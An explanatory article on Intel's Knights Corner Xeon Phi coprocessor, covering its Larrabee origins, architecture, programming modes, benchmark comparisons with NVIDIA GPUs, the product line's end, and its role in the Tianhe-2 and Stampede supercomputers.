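# Intel's Knights Corner Xeon Phi, the coprocessor in Tianhe-2

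## What was Knights Corner, and how did it work?

Knights Corner was the code name of Intel's first commercial Xeon Phi, a plug-in card with about 60 small processor cores that went on sale in November 2012. It was a coprocessor, or accelerator, which takes over heavy calculation from a computer's main processor. NVIDIA dominated that market with cards that grew out of its graphics processing units (GPUs). Intel's card used x86 cores, which follow the same basic instruction set as ordinary PCs and most servers, so that scientists could keep their existing programs and tools. The chip is best known for its use in Tianhe-2, the Chinese supercomputer that led the world ranking from June 2013 until June 2016, and for the US export controls that cut off the supply. Knights Corner cards provided most of Tianhe-2's theoretical speed.

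A supercomputer consists of many nodes, each a computer with its own processors and memory. In a node with coprocessors, the ordinary processor they attach to is called the host CPU. Scientific simulations mostly use double precision, arithmetic on numbers with fractions stored in 64 bits and accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Engineers measure speed in floating-point operations per second (flop/s), each operation being one addition or multiplication of such numbers. A gigaflop/s is a billion flop/s, a teraflop/s is a trillion, and a petaflop/s is a thousand trillion.

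Peak performance is the calculated rate a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. The Linpack benchmark, called HPL in its supercomputer version, measures the rate a machine achieves while solving a large system of linear equations in double precision. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ operations, and dividing that number by the elapsed time gives the rate. The TOP500 list, published every June and November, ranks the world's fastest known supercomputers by their Linpack rate. A cluster of prototype Knights Corner cards entered the list at number 150 in June 2012, as Smith (2012) noted in *Intel Announces Xeon Phi Family of Co-Processors*.

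### From Larrabee to Xeon Phi

Knights Corner's design grew out of Larrabee, a graphics chip that Intel began developing in 2005. Larrabee would draw 3D images with many x86 cores, doing in software much of what NVIDIA and AMD did in dedicated circuits. A modern CPU core works "out of order". Its circuits search ahead for instructions that can run early, which speeds up a single program but uses extra silicon and power. Seiler, Carmean and colleagues (2008) argued in *Larrabee* that for work that splits into many parallel pieces, the same silicon does more when it is used for many simple cores, each with a wide vector unit that applies one instruction to several numbers at once.

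"Larrabee: A Many-Core x86 Architecture for Visual Computing" compared the two cores of an Intel Core 2 Duo with ten simpler cores in a test design derived from the Pentium of the early 1990s, at roughly equal area and power. Each simple core had half the peak speed on a single stream of instructions, but together the ten could do 160 vector operations per clock cycle, against 8 for the Core 2 Duo. These were peak rates for a test design similar to Larrabee, not for Larrabee itself. A program benefits from the higher vector rate only if it fills the vector units.

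Intel never sold Larrabee as a graphics card. On 4 December 2009 it said that Larrabee's silicon and software were behind schedule and that the first chip would not launch as a graphics product, according to *Intel's Fourth Graphics Attempt* (Peddie, 2022). Shortly before, at a supercomputing conference, a slightly overclocked Larrabee had reached one teraflop/s on a single-precision (32-bit) matrix multiplication, which Peddie noted was a test of computing, not graphics. In May 2010 Intel dropped the retail graphics card "at least in the short-term", according to a statement quoted in *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU, Will Not Bring a Discrete Graphics Product* (Smith, 2010), and shifted the work to high-performance computing.

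A prototype, Knights Ferry, followed within days. *Intel Adapts Larrabee for HPC* (Halfhill, 2010) describes it as a card for software developers with 32 cores at 1.2 GHz and up to 2 GB of memory, and reports that Intel planned a first real product, Knights Corner, with at least 50 cores. For Knights Corner, Intel doubled each core's second-level cache to 512 KB and added hardware that fetches data before it is needed. In Intel's own laboratory tests, one core running one thread did more than 1.8 times as much work per cycle as a Knights Ferry core, according to *Intel Xeon Phi coprocessor (codename Knights Corner)*, a talk by a senior Intel engineer (Chrysos, 2012). Intel introduced the Xeon Phi name in June 2012 and launched the product on 12 November.

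Whether Larrabee failed depends on what Intel wanted from it. Tom Forsyth, an engineer on the core team, argued in a 2016 blog post, "Why Didn't Larrabee Fail?", that Intel had wanted something "CPU-like to program, but GPU-like in number crunching power" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Image Claims to Show 2nd-Gen Intel Larrabee Graphics Card*). The graphics side also worked, by his account, and ran hundreds of games through a software version of DirectX 11, Microsoft's graphics interface (PC Perspective, *Intel Larrabee Post Mortem by Tom Forsyth*, 2016). Forsyth wrote that Knights Corner was "literally the same chip" as the second Larrabee and still had texture circuits and a video output, though Intel neither tested them nor switched them on. *Feast of Intel Larrabee* (2022), by the collector yjfy, describes an early Knights Corner card, bought for 5,000 yuan, that had a monitor socket but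 produced no picture, which fits Forsyth's account.

Thomas Piazza, who led Intel's graphics architecture, was more critical. He said in 2010 that it was "impractical to try to do all the functions in software", as reported in TechRadar's *Intel: Larrabee was 'impractical'*. Smith concluded in May 2010 that Intel could not make the chip competitive in existing games. The Chip Letter's *Intel's Larabee Legacy*, an essay from 2026, blames the episode for leaving Intel without a competitive GPU when the AI boom came. It also cites a 2019 interview in which Pat Gelsinger, who had backed the project at Intel, said NVIDIA would be a fourth of its size had Intel stayed with Larrabee. The engineer Bryan Cantrill replied that Larrabee had been "an unusable disaster".

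Forsyth's account of the lineage is well supported. His claim that graphics was secondary is harder to reconcile with the 2008 paper, which presents Larrabee as an architecture for "visual computing" and describes a complete rendering system, or with Intel's admission in 2010 that it had missed key milestones. Larrabee failed as a graphics product. But Gelsinger's version also has a problem, because Intel kept developing the architecture for computing, which led to Knights Corner.

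### A calculation's path through the chip

Chrysos tested the chip's memory system by running a short loop, A[i] = k × B[i] + C[i], over arrays far too big for any cache.

In ordinary use, the arrays start in the host's memory and travel to the card over a PCI Express 2.0 link, the kind of connection graphics cards use, at up to 8 GB per second in each direction. The card stores them in GDDR5, fast memory developed for graphics cards. The 5110P, Intel's launch model, had 8 GB of this memory, with a bandwidth of 320 GB per second, 40 times that of the link. Filling the memory over the link takes at least a second.

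The card runs its own small Linux system. A program divides a loop among threads, which are separate streams of instructions. Each core holds four threads, so a 60-core card runs 240 at a time. A core issues up to two instructions per cycle, in program order, and only one can be a vector instruction. If an instruction needs data that has not arrived, its thread stalls and the core runs another thread. Ordinary Xeons also run more than one thread per core, but mainly to use idle arithmetic units. On the Xeon Phi, the four threads mostly hide memory delays, as De Gelas (2012) explained in *The Xeon Phi at work at TACC*.

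A core's four threads can't hide all the time spent waiting for data. Data in the first-level cache (32 KB per core) is available in about one cycle, and data in the second-level cache in 11 to 80, according to *Manycore Vector Chip* (2014), a set of LSU lecture notes. Fetching data from memory can take hundreds of cycles. So the chip also depends on prefetching, which means requesting data before the program needs it. Each core can track 16 regular streams of addresses and fetch ahead along them, which suits loops that read memory in a regular pattern. Compilers or programmers can also add prefetch instructions.

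The vector unit does the arithmetic. Each of its registers is 512 bits wide and holds eight double-precision numbers. A single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, multiplies eight elements of B by k and adds the eight matching elements of C. This counts as 16 floating-point operations, and the unit can start a new multiply-add every cycle. For loops that contain an "if", mask registers mark which of the eight results to keep. When the numbers are scattered in memory, a "gather" instruction collects them one 64-byte cache line at a time, so collecting eight numbers takes from one to eight passes, depending on how many lines they occupy.

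When a core finds the data in neither of its own caches, it sends a request onto a ring that connects all the cores and memory controllers. Tag directories spread around the ring record which lines each core's second-level cache holds. If another core has a copy, the data comes from there; otherwise the request goes on to memory. The same directories keep the caches coherent, meaning that all cores see writes to a given location in the same order. Before a core changes a line, the other caches must discard their copies. Programmers get shared memory that behaves as it does on a normal CPU, but this adds some traffic and uses some cache space. The 5110P's 30 MB of second-level cache is divided into 60 separate caches of 512 KB, so a line that ten cores are reading takes up space in ten of them.

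The ring's data path is 64 bytes wide in each direction, and separate rings carry addresses and coherence messages. Intel's simulations indicated that the address and coherence rings would saturate before all the cores were busy, so Intel doubled them, which raised performance on the test loop by more than 40%. Streaming stores added a further 30% or more. Normally a cache reads a line of A from memory before overwriting it, so each vector step of the loop moves four lines, or 256 bytes. A streaming store skips that read, which reduces the total to 192 bytes.

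Even so, the loop moves 192 bytes for every 16 operations, so at the full 320 GB per second it can run at about 27 gigaflop/s, less than 3% of the card's peak. Programs got near the peak only by using each number many times while it was in cache. For a simulation on a grid, this meant cutting the grid into blocks that fit the 512 KB caches and doing as much work as possible on one block before moving to the next.

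AMD and NVIDIA had long argued that x86 compatibility would burden any such chip. Chrysos put the x86-specific circuits at under 2% of the area of a core and its second-level cache. That figure rebuts the narrow complaint about instruction decoding, but it excludes the directories, coherence traffic and other features carried over from CPUs, which may have been the larger burden.

### Peak performance and the models

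The double-precision peak of any Knights Corner card is the number of cores, times 16 operations per cycle, times the clock rate. For the 5110P:

60 × 16 × 1.053 GHz = 1,011 gigaflop/s

The die had 62 cores, and Intel sold it with 57 to 61 of them enabled. Tianhe-2 used the 31S1P model, which was slower and ran cooler than the 7120P.

| Model | Cores | Clock (GHz) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Rated power (W) | Peak, double precision (gigaflop/s) |
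|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5110P | 60 | 1.053 | 8 | 320 | 225 | 1,011 |
| 7120P | 61 | 1.238 | 16 | 352 | 300 | 1,208 |
| 31S1P | 57 | 1.100 | 8 | 320 | 270 | 1,003 |

Most programs fall well short of this peak. A loop that only adds can reach at most half of it, because there are no multiplications to fuse with the additions. Code that handles one number at a time uses only one of the eight vector lanes, so it can reach an eighth of the peak at best, about 126 gigaflop/s on the 5110P. Even perfect vector code is limited to 17 gigaflop/s if it runs on a single core. According to Smith, Intel's stated goal in June 2012 was a teraflop/s of "real world" double-precision performance. The 5110P's theoretical maximum was barely above that, so in practice no program running on it would reach the goal.

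### Why Xeon programs would not run on it

Programs compiled for Xeon processors did not run on Knights Corner, even though its cores were x86, because its vector instructions were different. Larrabee's designers had taken the Pentium's original instruction set, which predated Intel's vector extensions, and added 64-bit support and a new set of vector instructions. Meanwhile, Intel's mainstream processors had acquired SSE, with 128-bit registers, and later AVX, with 256-bit registers. Knights Corner had no circuitry to execute either. Its own vector instructions used 512-bit registers, included masks and gathers that SSE lacked, and had different binary encodings.

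The card's lack of SSE support affected even programs with no vector code, because 64-bit x86 software conventionally uses the SSE registers for everyday floating-point arithmetic and for passing floating-point numbers between functions. Practically any scientific program built for a Xeon therefore contained instructions the card could not execute.

Knights Corner was compatible with existing software at the source-code level. Programmers could recompile existing Fortran, C or C++ code for it with the compiler option "-mmic", and Perils of Parallel (2011), a blog on parallel computing, suspected that this was why Intel had not abandoned Larrabee. Intel later brought the 512-bit approach into its official instruction set as AVX-512, but with new encodings. Knights Landing, the second-generation Xeon Phi of 2016, used AVX-512 and ran ordinary Xeon programs, but programmers had to recompile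 code built for Knights Corner.

### Offload, native and symmetric modes

Programmers could use the card in three ways. In its system guide for developers, Intel (2012) described a version of each that used the Message Passing Interface (MPI), the standard library through which the processes of a supercomputer program exchange data.

In offload mode, the main program runs on the host and sends parts of itself to the card. The programmer marks each heavy loop with a compiler directive and lists the arrays to copy in and the results to copy back. The compiler then builds those loops for the card and the rest for the host. Slow transfers over the PCI Express link can limit performance. Chrysos's loop needs 16 bytes of input for every two operations, so if the arrays have to cross the link each time, it cannot exceed one gigaflop/s however fast the card is. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices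 takes about two trillion operations, or two seconds at peak, while the 2.4 GB of traffic takes only 0.3 seconds. Linpack spends nearly all its time on matrix multiplication, which is one reason accelerators do well on it. For other programs, the solution was to leave data on the card between offloaded loops.

Native mode avoided the copying by running the whole program on the card. The programmer recompiled everything, including libraries, moved the result to the card, logged in to its Linux system over a network connection through the PCI Express slot, and started the program there. No directives were needed. But the entire program had to fit in the card's memory. One MPI process for each of 240 threads would have left about 34 MB per process on a 5110P, so programmers usually ran fewer processes and split each into threads. Any part of the program that could not run in parallel ran slowly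 on one simple core at about 1 GHz. Intel's marketing stressed this standalone use, according to Smith. SemiAccurate's *Intel details Knights Corner architecture at long last* (2012) predicted that most users would not bother with it.

In symmetric mode, the host and card worked as peers, each running MPI processes of the same program. The card had its own operating system and network address, so MPI could treat it as another node in the cluster. The programmer compiled the source twice, once for the Xeon and once for the card, and launched both versions together. Porting could be easy, and SemiAccurate's contacts with early hardware found it simpler than they had expected, but getting good speed took more work. A Xeon core and a Knights Corner core took quite different amounts of time to finish the same task, so a program that gave every process an equal share spent much of its run waiting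 for the slower ones. The programmer had to measure both and divide the work accordingly, then do it again when the problem or the machine changed.

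## How did it compare with NVIDIA's GPUs, and why did the line end?

NVIDIA launched its Tesla K20 and K20X cards in November 2012, the same week as Intel's Xeon Phi. The K20X had a higher double-precision peak than Intel's 5110P, 1.31 teraflop/s against 1.01, at nearly the same rated power (235 watts against 225), so its peak per watt was about a quarter higher. Intel's card had more memory bandwidth, 320 GB per second against 250. Several early independent tests instead used the K20, with a peak of 1.17 teraflop/s and 208 GB per second of bandwidth, and the SE10P, a 61-core Xeon Phi with 352 GB per second.

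### Peak and measured speed

Knights Corner could reach its peak arithmetic rate, but only under ideal conditions. In *An Empirical Study of Intel Xeon Phi*, Fang, Varbanescu and colleagues (2013) tested the components of a 5110P separately and reached its theoretical peak of 1,008 gigaflop/s by running 240 threads that did nothing but fused multiply-adds. One thread per core was not enough, because a core can't issue instructions from the same thread in two consecutive cycles.

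Memory bandwidth fell much further short. On the same card, reads reached at most 164 GB per second, about half the nominal figure, and writes reached 76, or 120 with streaming stores. The ring was at least part of the reason. In *Performance Evaluation of Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on Intel Xeon Phi*, Saule, Kaya and Çatalyürek (2013) measured 183 GB per second on a pre-release SE10P and put the ring's theoretical limit at 220, so the cores could not receive the 352 that the memory could supply.

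NVIDIA's K20 came closer to its specified bandwidth than Intel's SE10P did. Teodoro, Kurc and colleagues (2013) ran a standard bandwidth test on both cards in *Comparative Performance Analysis of Intel Xeon Phi, GPU, and CPU*. The SE10P reached 160 GB per second and the K20 reached 148, giving Intel a lead of 8%, compared with about 70% in their specifications.

NVIDIA's GPUs of that generation ran threads in groups of 32 that executed the same instruction together, so a group behaved much like a vector unit. The programmer wrote code for a single thread in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, and the hardware grouped the threads. To hide memory delays, each of the GPU's processing blocks could keep up to 64 groups ready and switch between them whenever one had to wait, while a Xeon Phi core had four threads. Each block also had a small, fast memory that its threads shared, and the GPU avoided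 the traffic needed to keep all its caches coherent.

### Regular and scattered memory access

Teodoro and colleagues wanted to analyse microscope images of brain tumours by finding the cell nuclei and then measuring the texture and shape of each. They wrote eleven of the operations in CUDA for the K20. They wrote the same operations in C++ for the Xeon Phi and a pair of ordinary Xeons, using OpenMP, a standard set of directives for dividing loops among threads.

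Six operations processed the image's pixels in a regular order. On the three that did little arithmetic per pixel, the K20 was about 1.25 times as fast as the Xeon Phi. On the three that did more arithmetic, the two cards were about equal, and both were about 1.9 times as fast as the pair of Xeons. Among operations with irregular access, the K20 was twice as fast as the Xeon Phi at computing each pixel's distance to the background, where every access is irregular, and 1.33 times as fast at two flood-fill operations that begin with regular passes over the image.

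Small test programs, each exercising one capability, gave larger differences:

| Measured rate | Two Xeons | Xeon Phi SE10P | NVIDIA K20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular memory access (GB/s) | 78 | 160 | 148 |
| Random reads (MB/s) | 305 | 399 | 895 |
| Random writes (MB/s) | 74 | 16 | 126 |
| Atomic additions, one shared variable (millions/s) | 134 | 55 | 693 |
| Atomic additions, separate variables (millions/s) | 2,200 | 906 | 38,630 |

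The Xeon Phi performed random writes at less than a quarter of the two Xeons' rate. Teodoro and colleagues attributed this to cache coherence, since scattered writes from 60 cores caused heavy traffic on the ring. When many threads update the same counters, programs need atomic additions, which no other thread can interrupt. Knights Corner had no vector version of these, so its slow cores had to do them one number at a time. The two operations that depended on atomics ran faster on the Xeons.

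The study's charts plot every speedup against a single Xeon core, which makes the gains from both accelerators look very large. Compared with all 16 cores of the two Xeons, the Xeon Phi was at best 1.9 times as fast, as noted above, and it was only slightly faster on the complete application.

### Sparse matrices and particle physics

Many simulations spend most of their time multiplying a vector by a sparse matrix, one whose entries are nearly all zero. The program stores only the nonzero entries, each as an 8-byte value and a 4-byte column number, so it reads 12 bytes for every two operations, one multiplication and one addition. At the roughly 180 GB per second that Saule and colleagues measured, the Xeon Phi could do at most 30 gigaflop/s, about 3% of its peak, however good the code.

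The tests ran 22 matrices on the SE10P Xeon Phi, two NVIDIA cards (the K20 and the older C2050) and two pairs of Xeons. The Xeon Phi was fastest on 12 matrices, a GPU on nine, and a pair of Xeons on one. The K20 ran at between 4.9 and 13.2 gigaflop/s, while the Xeon Phi reached 22 on its best matrix. The Xeon Phi did well when the nonzero entries in a row sat close together, because one pass of the gather instruction could then collect several numbers. For most matrices, the delay of each memory access limited its speed. A fourth thread per core still made a clear difference, which it would not have done if the memory system had been saturated. The separate caches also slowed it, because the same part of the vector could cross the ring 61 times in a badly ordered matrix.

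This was a good result for Intel on irregular work, but it is hard to square with the image-analysis tests. Software may be part of the explanation. Saule and colleagues wrote their own code for the Xeon Phi but used NVIDIA's stock library, cuSPARSE, on the GPUs. *A unified sparse matrix data format for efficient general sparse matrix-vector multiply* (2013) used the same improved storage format on both chips. The format sorts nearby rows by length, groups them into blocks, and pads the rows in a block to equal length so that each vector lane can work on its own row. On smaller matrices that fitted in the Xeon Phi's caches, the card ran 1.5 to 4 times as fast with this format as with Intel's usual one. For large matrices, the measured bandwidths implied ceilings of 27.5 gigaflop/s for the Xeon Phi and 25.2 for the K20, and both reached around 80% of their ceiling on most matrices with long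 rows, so the two chips performed similarly when their software was comparable.

Tests in lattice quantum chromodynamics (QCD), which simulates quarks on a four-dimensional grid, show how much software could affect performance. *Performance of Kepler GTX Titan GPUs and Xeon Phi System* (2013) reported that a 5110P ran a QCD equation solver ten times slower than a GTX Titan, a consumer NVIDIA card, and five times slower than the much older GTX 480, even though Intel's compiler had vectorised the code. Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2014), in *Code Optimization on Kepler GPUs and Xeon Phi*, also found a 7120P "significantly inferior" to a GTX Titan Black on their solver.

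But Kaczmarek, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *HISQ inverter on Intel Xeon Phi and NVIDIA GPUs*, tuned a solver of the same general kind for both architectures and passed 250 gigaflop/s on each. They more than doubled the speed by solving several systems with the same matrix at once, which let them use each piece of the matrix more times per load from memory. The comparison doesn't seem to have favoured Intel, since they ran NVIDIA's K40 at its highest clock rate and left memory error correction on throughout, according to a companion paper, *Conjugate gradient solvers on Intel Xeon Phi and NVIDIA GPUs* (2014). The physics codes differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a tenfold gap in one code and rough parity in the other suggest that most of the tenfold gap came from the program.

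### Would existing x86 code carry over?

Intel promised that programmers wouldn't have to do this kind of work twice. *Multicore processor wars* quotes James Reinders, Intel's software evangelist, as saying that Knights Corner would run "an enormous volume of code that will never run on GPGPUs", meaning GPUs used for general computing.

In April 2012, before the chip was on sale, NVIDIA's Steve Scott replied in *No Free Lunch for Intel MIC (or GPU’s)*. He accepted that a recompiled program might run but thought that few would run well. He said that native mode ran serial code slowly and had too little memory for most scientific programs, which expected 1 to 2 GB per core. He also saw trouble with both common ways of dividing the work. If each core ran its own MPI process, more than 50 processes would compete for one network connection. Programs that used OpenMP mostly applied it to small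 inner loops, which might keep a few cores busy but not 50 with vector units. Scott concluded that programmers would have to restructure their code for either company's accelerator.

NVIDIA had an interest in saying so, but some independent developers agreed. On launch day, the developers of PETSc, a widely used library for solving scientific equations, discussed recompiling it and running it on the card and the host together. One developer called this "a good way to get terrible performance". Rupp (2012) agreed, pointing out that scientists already struggled to get programs to scale on ordinary multicore processors.

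The best test of the claim is a case study by Fang, Sips and colleagues, in *Test-Driving Intel Xeon Phi*, who took an existing OpenMP program that tracks white blood cells in video and recompiled it for a 5110P without changing a line. It worked. It also ran at half the speed that it had on two six-core Xeons. There were two causes:

- The program gave each thread one cell to track, and the video had 36 cells, so more than 200 of the card's 240 threads had nothing to do.
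- The compiler could not vectorise the main loops because the data sat behind pointers to pointers, so the program used one vector lane in eight.

An expert programmer spent two days vectorising the code by hand, which doubled its length from about 200 lines to 400 and cut the time per frame on a single thread from 31 seconds to 8.5. Tracking the cells in parallel brought it down to 0.7 seconds, and splitting the work on each cell among several threads brought it to 0.1. The untouched parallel version must have taken about 1.2 seconds, so tuning made the program roughly 12 times as fast. (The 310-fold gain from 31 seconds is true but compares the whole card with one slow thread.)

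The K20 took 0.06 seconds. Its threads could combine their partial results in shared memory, while the Xeon Phi's cores had to pass them between caches, which took about 250 cycles each time. The two Xeons took 0.6 seconds, but nobody had vectorised their version by hand. Fang and colleagues thought hand vectorisation might have made it up to four times as fast, which would have cut the Xeon Phi's lead from sixfold to about 1.5 times.

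Scott was mostly right about performance. The remedy, vectorising code by hand, also undermined Intel's argument, because the resulting code no longer ran on ordinary Xeons. Bernaschi, Bisson and Salvadore's *Multi-Kepler GPU vs. multi-Intel MIC for spin systems simulations* reports that basically the same code could be used on a Xeon and a Xeon Phi, but the coprocessor's speed varied dramatically.

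Intel's claim about compatibility had some merit, though. Teodoro and colleagues built their Xeon Phi and Xeon programs from the same source, and where the compiler failed to optimize a loop, they could often fix it with a one-line directive. For the flood-fill operations, they gave each Xeon Phi thread an ordinary C++ queue, while the GPU needed a complex hierarchical queue that they had to design themselves. Compatibility made it easier to get a correct program running, but it did much less to make that program fast, and speed was the reason to buy an accelerator.

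### Neural networks

Researchers trained neural networks on Knights Corner. *The Potential of the Intel Xeon Phi for Supervised Deep Learning* (2015) introduced CHAOS, a method for training convolutional networks, the standard type for recognising images. Training adjusts a network's weights after each example, which is hard to divide among 240 threads because each adjustment depends on the ones before. With CHAOS, the threads work on different images and update the weights after a short delay, in whatever order they finish. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, *CHAOS* (2017) reports speedups of up to 103 times over one Xeon Phi thread, 14 times over one thread on a Xeon E5, and 58 times over one on a Core i5. The method scaled well, but none of these baselines is a GPU, and all three are single threads. A Xeon E5 with eight or twelve busy cores could have closed most of the 14-fold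 gap.

The reason deep learning settled on GPUs is less clear. Training is mostly dense matrix arithmetic, which suited Knights Corner better than scattered memory access did, so the chip's worst weaknesses don't explain the choice. Speed is part of the answer, since neural networks need only single precision or less, and the K20X's single-precision peak was 3.95 teraflop/s against about 2 for the 5110P. Timing probably mattered more. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom, won an image-recognition contest in autumn 2012 after training on two consumer NVIDIA cards, just before the Xeon Phi went on sale. Researchers then built their tools on CUDA, and NVIDIA released cuDNN, a tuned library for neural networks, in 2014. When Intel promoted the next Xeon Phi for deep learning in 2016, it compared the chip with older GPUs. NVIDIA criticised the comparison, as did Feldman (2016)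 in *NVIDIA Rebuts Intels Claims of Superiority in Deep Learning*.

### Knights Landing and the end of the line

Knights Landing, which Intel launched in June 2016, fixed many of the problems these tests had exposed. It had up to 72 cores, now with out-of-order execution and two vector units each, and a peak of just over 3 teraflop/s. A two-dimensional mesh replaced the ring. The package held 16 GB of fast memory that could deliver more than 400 GB per second, and the chip could also use up to 384 GB of ordinary memory. Since it could boot by itself and serve as a node's only processor, programs no longer had to copy data over PCI Express, and they could run without recompiling.

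Knights Landing was late, however. *Exact diagonalization of quantum lattice models on coprocessors* (2015) still described its release as expected before the end of 2015. By then NVIDIA had moved from the K20X to the K40, which had a peak of 1.66 teraflop/s. In 2016 it released the P100, which reached about 5 teraflop/s and had much more bandwidth than Knights Landing's fast memory. Knights Landing was far better than Knights Corner, but it was no closer to NVIDIA's best card in peak speed.

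Intel had planned a third generation, Knights Hill, on its 10-nanometre manufacturing process. It was to power Aurora, a 180-petaflop/s supercomputer due at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois in 2018. Intel cancelled the chip in November 2017, saying that it would replace it with a new platform and architecture for exascale machines, which can perform a million trillion operations per second. A month later it released Knights Mill, a variant of Knights Landing with faster low-precision arithmetic for neural networks. Intel took its last orders for Knights Landing processors in August 2018 and scheduled the last shipments for July 2019. The dates for Knights Mill were August 2019 and July 2020. Intel told customers that it was discontinuing the processors because demand had shifted to its other products.

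*Coprocessors* (2019) more bluntly attributes the end of the line to the Xeon Phi's failure to compete with GPUs, and counts 128 supercomputers with NVIDIA GPUs on a single list. That is an outside judgement, and Intel's long delays with its 10-nanometre process must also have hurt Knights Hill. But Intel's next step supports the judgement, because Intel GPUs provided most of Aurora's computing power when it finally went into service. In 2026 Intel remains a minor supplier of accelerators. Samples of Crescent Island, its data-centre GPU for running AI models, are due to reach customers in the second half of the year.

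## What did it do in Tianhe-2 and Stampede?

Tianhe-2, or Milky Way-2, contained 48,000 Knights Corner cards, more than any other machine. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) designed it for the National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou, with money from a national technology programme, Guangdong province and the city. It took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2013, two years before observers expected it to be ready. Stampede, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin, had fewer than 7,000 cards, but it opened to researchers earlier, and public records show how much they used the cards.

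### From one node to 54.9 petaflop/s

Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500 list, visited NUDT in 2013 and described the machine in a report that June. Each node had two 12-core Xeons running at 2.2 GHz and three 31S1P cards. Xeons of that generation could do eight double-precision operations per core per cycle, which gave each one a peak of 0.2112 teraflop/s. The peak of a node was therefore:

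2 × 0.2112 + 3 × 1.003 = 3.431 teraflop/s

Tianhe-2 had 16,000 nodes in 125 cabinets of 128 nodes each, with a combined peak of 54.9 petaflop/s. The coprocessors supplied about 88% of that peak.

The 31S1P had 57 working cores, fewer than the 60 or 61 in Intel's higher-end Knights Corner cards. Intel said that these were early chips and that yield, the share of chips made without defects, was low. Switching off five of the 62 cores on each die let Intel sell chips it would otherwise have had to discard.

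NUDT built much of the rest itself. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) lists the network, front-end processors, operating system and software tools as Chinese developments. The network, TH Express-2, used NUDT's own chips and a "fat tree" layout, in which capacity increases towards the top of the tree to avoid congestion there. The front end, which handled logins and services, ran on 4,096 FT-1500 processors, 16-core NUDT chips with a peak of 144 gigaflop/s each. Together, these processors would have added only about 1% to the machine's peak.

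The Chinese manufacturer Inspur delivered the first nodes in early April 2013. NUDT then assembled the system, debugged it and ran the benchmark in about eight weeks, according to Intel's *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org*. China made the parts that connected the nodes, but American chips did nearly all of the arithmetic.

### Why NUDT moved away from GPUs

NUDT had already built two large machines with GPUs. Tianhe-1, announced in 2009, used AMD cards, and Tianhe-1A, which led the TOP500 in November 2010, used NVIDIA's M2050. Programmers had to write the accelerated parts of their code with AMD's tools for the first and in CUDA for the second.

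Intel's announcement presented Tianhe-2 as the solution. It called the design "neo-heterogeneous", meaning that the node mixed two kinds of processor but programmers could use the same languages and directives for both. *Scalability-Centric System Design for Large Scale Computing*, a set of slides by Yutong Lu, one of the machine's designers, compared GPUs with the Xeon Phi. Lu wrote that GPUs had a "steep learning curve", while the Xeon Phi was relatively easy to start with and came with support from Intel. Lu also listed an advantage of GPUs on Tianhe-1A, where they could exchange data directly with the network, which improved MPI communication by about 40%.

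NUDT's programming researchers were less positive about the Xeon Phi. In *OpenMC*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2014) grouped Intel's offload directives with CUDA and AMD's tools, and called this style of programming "ad hoc, fairly complex". They also wanted programs to use the host Xeons, which offloading tended to leave idle. Their alternative, OpenMC, was a set of directives that treated all the processors in a node as one pool of workers.

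In tests on six applications, OpenMC programs on nodes with Xeon Phi cards averaged 56.5% of the speed of hand-tuned code, with about 15% extra coding. On nodes with GPUs, they averaged 59.6%, with about 11% extra coding. Six programs are a small sample, and the percentages do not measure how hard the hand-tuning was. But the Xeon Phi did slightly worse than the GPU, and it should have done noticeably better if a shared instruction set had made nodes much easier to program.

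### Tianhe-2 and Titan

Tianhe-2 displaced Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Each of Titan's 18,688 nodes had one 16-core AMD Opteron processor and one NVIDIA K20X. The table uses the official figures in TOP500's *June 2013* (2013), whose web page now labels Tianhe-2 as "Tianhe-2A", the name of its later, rebuilt form.

| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | Titan | Stampede |
|---|---|---|---|
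| Accelerators per node | 3 Xeon Phi 31S1P | 1 NVIDIA K20X | 1 Xeon Phi SE10P |
| Peak (petaflop/s) | 54.90 | 27.11 | 8.52 |
| Linpack (petaflop/s) | 33.86 | 17.59 | 5.17 |
| Share of peak reached | 62% | 65% | 61% |
| Power (megawatts) | 17.8 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Gigaflop/s per watt | 1.90 | 2.14 | 1.15 |

Tianhe-2 was nearly twice as fast as Titan because it was much larger. *June 2013 Top500 List Published* (Smith, 2013) emphasised the "brute force" involved, since no earlier TOP500 machine had drawn even 13 megawatts. Titan reached a slightly higher share of its peak performance and was slightly more energy efficient.

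These small differences in system efficiency don't measure the differences between the chips. By rated power, the K20X had about 50% more peak performance per watt than the 31S1P (5.6 gigaflop/s against 3.7), yet Titan was only 13% more efficient than Tianhe-2. Titan had an ordinary processor, memory and a network connection for every GPU, while Tianhe-2 shared such hardware among three coprocessors. At their rated power, the accelerators account for about 73% of Tianhe-2's consumption and only 53% of Titan's. The system figures therefore hide most of the GPU's advantage. Stampede also used Knights Corner, but it was 40% less efficient than Tianhe-2, a far bigger gap than the one between Tianhe-2 and Titan.

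The share of peak is just as hard to interpret. Lu reported that a single Tianhe-2 node reached 76.5% of its peak on Linpack, against 61.6% for the whole machine, so the nodes lost about a fifth of their speed when they had to work together. Lu's figures for Tianhe-1A, 71% for a node and 56.5% for the system, also show a loss of about a fifth, although the node in that test had two GPUs and Tianhe-1A's nodes had one. The network and the way the benchmark divided its work probably explain much of the loss on both machines.

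### Real applications

In NUDT's early application tests, one coprocessor ran at 70–80% of the speed of a node's two Xeons. Its peak speed was 2.4 times theirs, so the programs used the card about a third as effectively as they used the Xeons. Lu gave a similar ratio, 0.6 to 0.8, for an aerodynamics program that NUDT had optimized by dividing work between the processors, overlapping transfers with computation and rewriting loops for the vector units. If three cards each add 75% of the Xeons' speed, a node runs a little over three times as fast as it would without them, compared with about eight times based on peak speeds.

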